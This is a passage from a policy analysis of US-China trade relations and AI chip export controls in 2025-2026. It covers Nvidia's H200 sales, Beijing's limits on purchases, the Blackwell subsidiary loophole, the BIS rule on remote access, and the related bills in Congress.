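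That makes the industrial argument the stronger one. In his Council on Foreign Relations paper, McGuire warned that large sales could let China build some of the world's largest AI data centres, help its labs close the gap with leading American models, and compete with American companies to build data centres abroad. Nvidia replied that a ban pushes Chinese developers towards domestic chips, so the United States gives up sales without stopping China's progress for long.

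Huang also argued that Nvidia needed the Chinese market to pay for research in the United States. Sales at the 26% level would come to about 2.3 million B30As, worth about $50 billion at the reported price. But Nvidia was on course to earn about $155 billion from data-centre computing products in its 2026 financial year despite the restrictions on its Chinese business, so its research seems unlikely to have depended on China.

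Nvidia's extra revenue from selling to China and one of the main objections to those sales both depend on whether it could produce more chips. The B30A and B300 need the same advanced factories, packaging and fast memory. If these are scarce, sales to China take chips from American companies and bring Nvidia little new revenue, because it could have sold the chips to someone else. If production can grow, the revenue is new and the shortage disappears. The full financial benefit and the full shortage therefore cannot occur together. The table suggests that scarcity is the smaller issue. At the 26% level, it reduces the American lead from 4.0 to 3.3, but the sales themselves cause most of the total reduction.

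Lutnick and Bessent had a strategic reason for selling chips, though they were talking about the H20. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and Bessent feared that Huawei would build a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Some evidence supports their concern. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reported that Chinese developers had begun running strong models on chips from the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon, and training some models on domestic chips. It also linked US export controls to faster Chinese chip production, but only as a correlation, and China had its own goal of self-sufficiency. The plan to keep developers dependent also works only while Beijing lets them buy American chips, and Beijing had shown in September that it could stop them.

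The most disputed claim was that Nvidia's sales would hold back Huawei by taking its customers. Huang had said that China was "right behind us". Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, replied that Chinese hardware was improving but still faced major bottlenecks. The Institute for Progress objected more directly that Huawei was short of chips, not customers. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 B300 equivalents, at most 4% of American production. Only 5% to 20% of its AI chips were usable when they left the factory, against perhaps 60% to 80% of Blackwell chips. Every Huawei AI chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processor dies made in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. With supply this limited, Huawei can sell everything it makes even if Nvidia sells in China too, and Beijing can reserve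 some customers for it.

This is convincing for 2026 but less so for later years. Companies build factories for the demand they expect, and a Chinese market without Nvidia gives Huawei and its suppliers good reason to invest. The Institute for Progress would respond by restricting foreign supplies of fast memory and the machines China needs to make chips, especially those that print circuits onto silicon. If the United States and its allies could do that effectively, they would have little need to sell chips to weaken Huawei; otherwise, Huang's argument would become stronger each year. A version of his argument was soon influential. When Trump approved sales of the older H200 in December, he had concluded that Huawei already offered comparable systems, according to one unnamed person in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025).

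## The truce and the chip ban from November 2025 to December 2026

The truce lasted its full year, and in autumn 2026 the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. By then China had delivered only part of what it had promised, and American courts had struck down the tariffs at the centre of the deal.

### What each side delivered

In November 2026, China was on track to meet its pledge to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans that year, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). But it had made only a fraction of the other farm purchases it had promised, and its rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

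The rare earth shortfall matters more, because restoring those supplies was the main thing Washington wanted from Busan. It also casts doubt on the White House's description of the general licences as the "de facto removal" of China's older controls. If the licences had worked that way, shipments should have largely recovered within a year. Some buyers may have found other suppliers, but China dominates rare earth supply, so there cannot have been many.

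Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the slow pace was deliberate. "They won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once", he said, because China had learned to deliver step by step. China can withhold what it has not yet delivered if Washington turns tougher.

The United States made its tariff cut on time and kept the Affiliates Rule suspended. Trump had imposed both the fentanyl tariff and the reciprocal tariff under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives presidents economic powers in a national emergency, but judges later ruled such tariffs invalid. By the Congressional Research Service's method, losing both would lower the average tariff on Chinese goods from 39% to about 19%, twice the reduction Xi got at Busan.

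Washington may replace the tariffs it lost. China's tariff commission noted that Washington had repeatedly said it would do so using Section 301, the law on unfair trade practices, according to AsiaOne's *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The commission said it would adjust its own tariffs "in light of developments". For the time being, it kept a 10% tariff on American goods and left another 24 percentage points suspended. This confirms that China had not suspended "all" its retaliatory tariffs after Busan.

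### Three meetings and a two-month extension

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, a month later than he had planned after Busan. The meeting led to a Board of Trade, a joint body to manage trade between the two countries, and a framework for what the Chinese call a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The board did not meet until 13 November, and then by video, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

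Xi went to Washington in September, and the two leaders extended the truce by two months. Bessent said this would give them "more time to see what we can do on the economic front". The two sides also proposed tariff cuts on $60 billion of goods, including about $17 billion of American farm products, but had not finalised them by November. Ng puts the framework at $30 billion, which is probably each side's half. If so, farm products would make up more than half of the goods on which China was offering to cut tariffs.

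As in 2025, each government carried out the extension through its own announcements. On 9 November China extended its suspensions of port fees, the 24-point tariff and export controls on certain critical minerals until 10 January. It did the same for two sets of sanctions from April 2025. One had banned exports of goods with both civilian and military uses to 16 American entities, and the other had barred 11 American companies from trading with China or making new investments there. Under the suspensions, Chinese exporters must still apply for a licence to supply the 16 entities (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026), and Chinese firms must apply before dealing with the 11 companies (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms*, 2026). Beijing can refuse these applications.

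The United States extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) order, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), took effect on 9 November, the day the original suspension was due to end. BIS also said it would consider public comments on the rule in future rulemaking, so it does not seem to have given up the idea.

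Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour, during an Asia-Pacific summit. Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers". The Chinese account of the meeting said the two sides would draw up an action plan for the framework they had announced in May, but gave no timetable. It did not mention the truce, farm purchases, rare earths or chip controls.

Dan Wang, China director at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Reuters that strategically the United States had "gained nothing" from the year's meetings. That is a little harsh, since China's sweeping controls of October 2025 were still on hold, which helped every company that needs rare earths. But the United States had already secured that pause at Busan, and the 2026 meetings mostly prolonged it. Rogers Pay of Trivium China, another consultancy, thought stability was itself significant after the Republicans'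 losses in the November midterm elections.

Reuters expected the two leaders to extend the truce again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they do not, the Affiliates Rule, China's suspended mineral controls and its 24-point tariff are due to return in January.

### The H200 goes on sale, and Beijing limits purchases

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20 and about half that of the B30A, which the White House had reportedly refused to allow a month earlier.

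The government was to get 25%, up from 15% for the H20, and would now collect it as an import tariff. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the chips enter the United States before they go to China. The government charges the tariff when they arrive, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was probably a response to the legal problems with the H20 deal, because an import tariff is formally neither an export tax nor a licence fee. A court might not accept that distinction, since the chips enter the country only to leave it again.

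In January 2026 BIS eased its licensing policy to match. It would now review H200 applications individually, subject to security conditions, instead of refusing them by default. The Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that Nvidia had shipped only a "trivial" number of H200s under the licences (*US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). In August Nvidia said the first shipments had brought in less than 1% of its $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, or under $890 million (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, 2026). Sales of licensed Hopper products, including the H200, then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

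On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) noted that the US had approved the sales.

The most likely reason is that Beijing would not let enough H200s into China. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, though several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. Measured by TPP, 600,000 H200s equal about 158,000 of Nvidia's flagship B300s. The Institute for Progress had forecast that all Chinese chipmakers would produce the equivalent of 167,000 B300s in 2026. If the Reuters figure is right, Beijing was holding back imported chips equal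 to nearly a year of forecast domestic production while Chinese companies were short of computing power.

There is some reason to doubt the figure of 600,000 chips. Nvidia's two quarters of licensed sales come to less than $3.3 billion, which would be under $5,500 per chip, when even the weaker H20 cost at least $10,000. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or there were fewer of them.

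In 2025, McGuire thought that China was refusing the H20 to get a better offer. The H200 was a much better offer, and China restricted that too. It may have been holding out for Blackwell, but it seems more likely that it was allowing in enough American chips for the largest companies' most pressing work and reserving the remaining demand for Huawei and other domestic suppliers.

### Blackwell chips outside China

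While Nvidia struggled to deliver H200s to China, Chinese companies may have been buying Blackwell chips elsewhere. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, June 2026) described officials' concern that the companies had legally bought Blackwell servers through subsidiaries in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia.

The gap came from a drafting accident. Since November 2023 the United States had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the company was buying. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and moved the existing requirement for the most powerful chips into it. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It had meant to drop the new worldwide system, but exporters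 could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered them a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the requirement had applied to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries since 2023 and still did. On that view, there had been confusion about the rule but never a legal loophole. But BIS also told legitimate data centres that they could keep using the chips they already had, which suggests that it did not expect to punish many past buyers.

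Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) called the number unclear and noted that Nvidia's newer Rubin processors might be among them. One anonymous industry source told Reuters that Chinese-linked companies abroad might have received hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. If just 200,000 of those were B300s, they would provide more computing power than the Institute for Progress expected from China's entire 2026 chip production. Chinese companies would then have had an easier way to get Blackwell technology than the B30A, the focus of much of the argument in 2025.

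### What the November 2026 rule closes

The May guidance dealt with buying chips, but a Chinese company could still rent them by paying a data centre in another country to run its work over the internet. The existing rules did not cover this because the chips never reached a Chinese owner. On 15 November BIS released an interim final rule, a type of rule that takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It came into force on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

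Under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will review applications case by case. (The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" throughout, following an executive order.)

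"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 200 B300s or 758 H200s, which is very little for a modern data centre. BIS adds together data centres that share resources as one network, so operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among them. They also need a licence if they start serving Chinese customers above the limit after the chips arrive. Those already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

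A Chinese company could perhaps still rent small amounts of computing power from many unconnected operators. Such scattered chips would be of little use for training a leading model, but they might be enough to run a finished one. The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" could be a bigger gap. These programs choose what shoppers and social media users see, and some of the Chinese companies most interested in advanced AI also run enormous shopping and video platforms. A regulator would have to check what the chips were being used for.

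The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusual risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The rule also tightens controls on chips that Chinese firms design but have made abroad. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip, and BIS removed some of the ways to overcome that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. BIS also repealed the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after it had stopped enforcing it.

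The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is a strange thing to include in a press release, but it fits with the divisions within the administration over chip exports that Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reported. Bessent, who runs the Treasury, had negotiated the truce, and in the summer of 2025 the administration had reportedly frozen new export controls to protect the trade talks. His department, which was in charge of those talks, was now directing a new control in the week of a summit, though Xi still came to the airport to greet Trump.

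### Trump's two answers on Blackwell

In Shenzhen, Trump told Fox News that in two or three years he would tell Nvidia, "You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else" (*Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*, 2026). When a reporter asked him on 29 November whether China should have access to Blackwell, he replied, "No, they shouldn't have. No, not to Blackwell" (Times of Oman, *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips*, 2026).

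The two answers are probably compatible, since the first was about the future and the second about the present. In the same conversation on 29 November, Trump said that Nvidia had two new chips coming that would "make Blackwell obsolete", which was his condition for selling it. Bessent had suggested much the same in November 2025. Trump's approval of the H200 followed the same logic, because that chip was then a generation behind Nvidia's best. But "two or three years" would mean between November 2028 and November 2029, and Trump's term ends in January 2029, so his successor may well make the decision.

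### The bills in Congress

Many members of Congress did not want to leave the decision to any president. The Commerce Department can approve or refuse chip exports without asking Congress, as it did with the H200. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had his AI Overwatch Act added to the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The table describes the AI Overwatch Act and three related bills, based on Rozen's *Explainer-Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely* (2026) and Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

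| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips; restrict remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines for China, including those of the Dutch firm ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron; give allies 150 days to align their own controls |
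| Remote Access Security Act | Give the Commerce Department authority over Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad |

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, but the Senate had not voted on it by mid-November. BIS then issued a rule without the Act, regulating the export of the chips rather than the rental service. A statute would give such controls a stronger legal basis. Morrison Foerster called some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals "contestable".

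Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the NDAA, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). Lobbying had worked in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House support, got the Gain AI Act removed from that year's defence bill. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned 11 days later. Rozen reported that the controversy had increased scrutiny of Nvidia in Congress, where House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for new restrictions.

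On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval needed to include the measures. Bloomberg reported that Congress could release the text within days. Both chambers would still have to pass the bill and Trump would have to sign it, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. At a hearing the same day, Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill and now said it supported the bill.

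The AI Overwatch Act may change little for Blackwell, because BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for these chips. If the bill became law in December 2026, an 18-month ban would last until about June 2028, some months before the earliest date Trump has mentioned for selling them. The ban would mainly stop him from allowing sales sooner, for instance in return for rare earths. The 30-day review could matter more, because it would let Congress block licences for chips like the H200, which Trump was willing to sell.

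The industry's objections are mostly about cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, said that mandatory tracking could be expensive. Yet on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its processors for government audits, so tracking is evidently feasible for at least some of the market. Nvidia's concern about remote access is more credible. It said in July that the remote access bill could have "a material impact on our business", and Chinese companies that rent its chips abroad indirectly provide sales it can no longer make in China. ASML, which expected China to provide about 20% of its 2026 revenue, has the most to lose from the MATCH Act. An earlier version of that bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to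 allow the work with American permission.

Beijing has vowed to retaliate against such curbs, according to Reuters, though Shen said that Chinese officials regard the noise from Washington as "a natural part of the relationship". China could retaliate without a new measure by letting its suspended mineral controls come back on 10 January.
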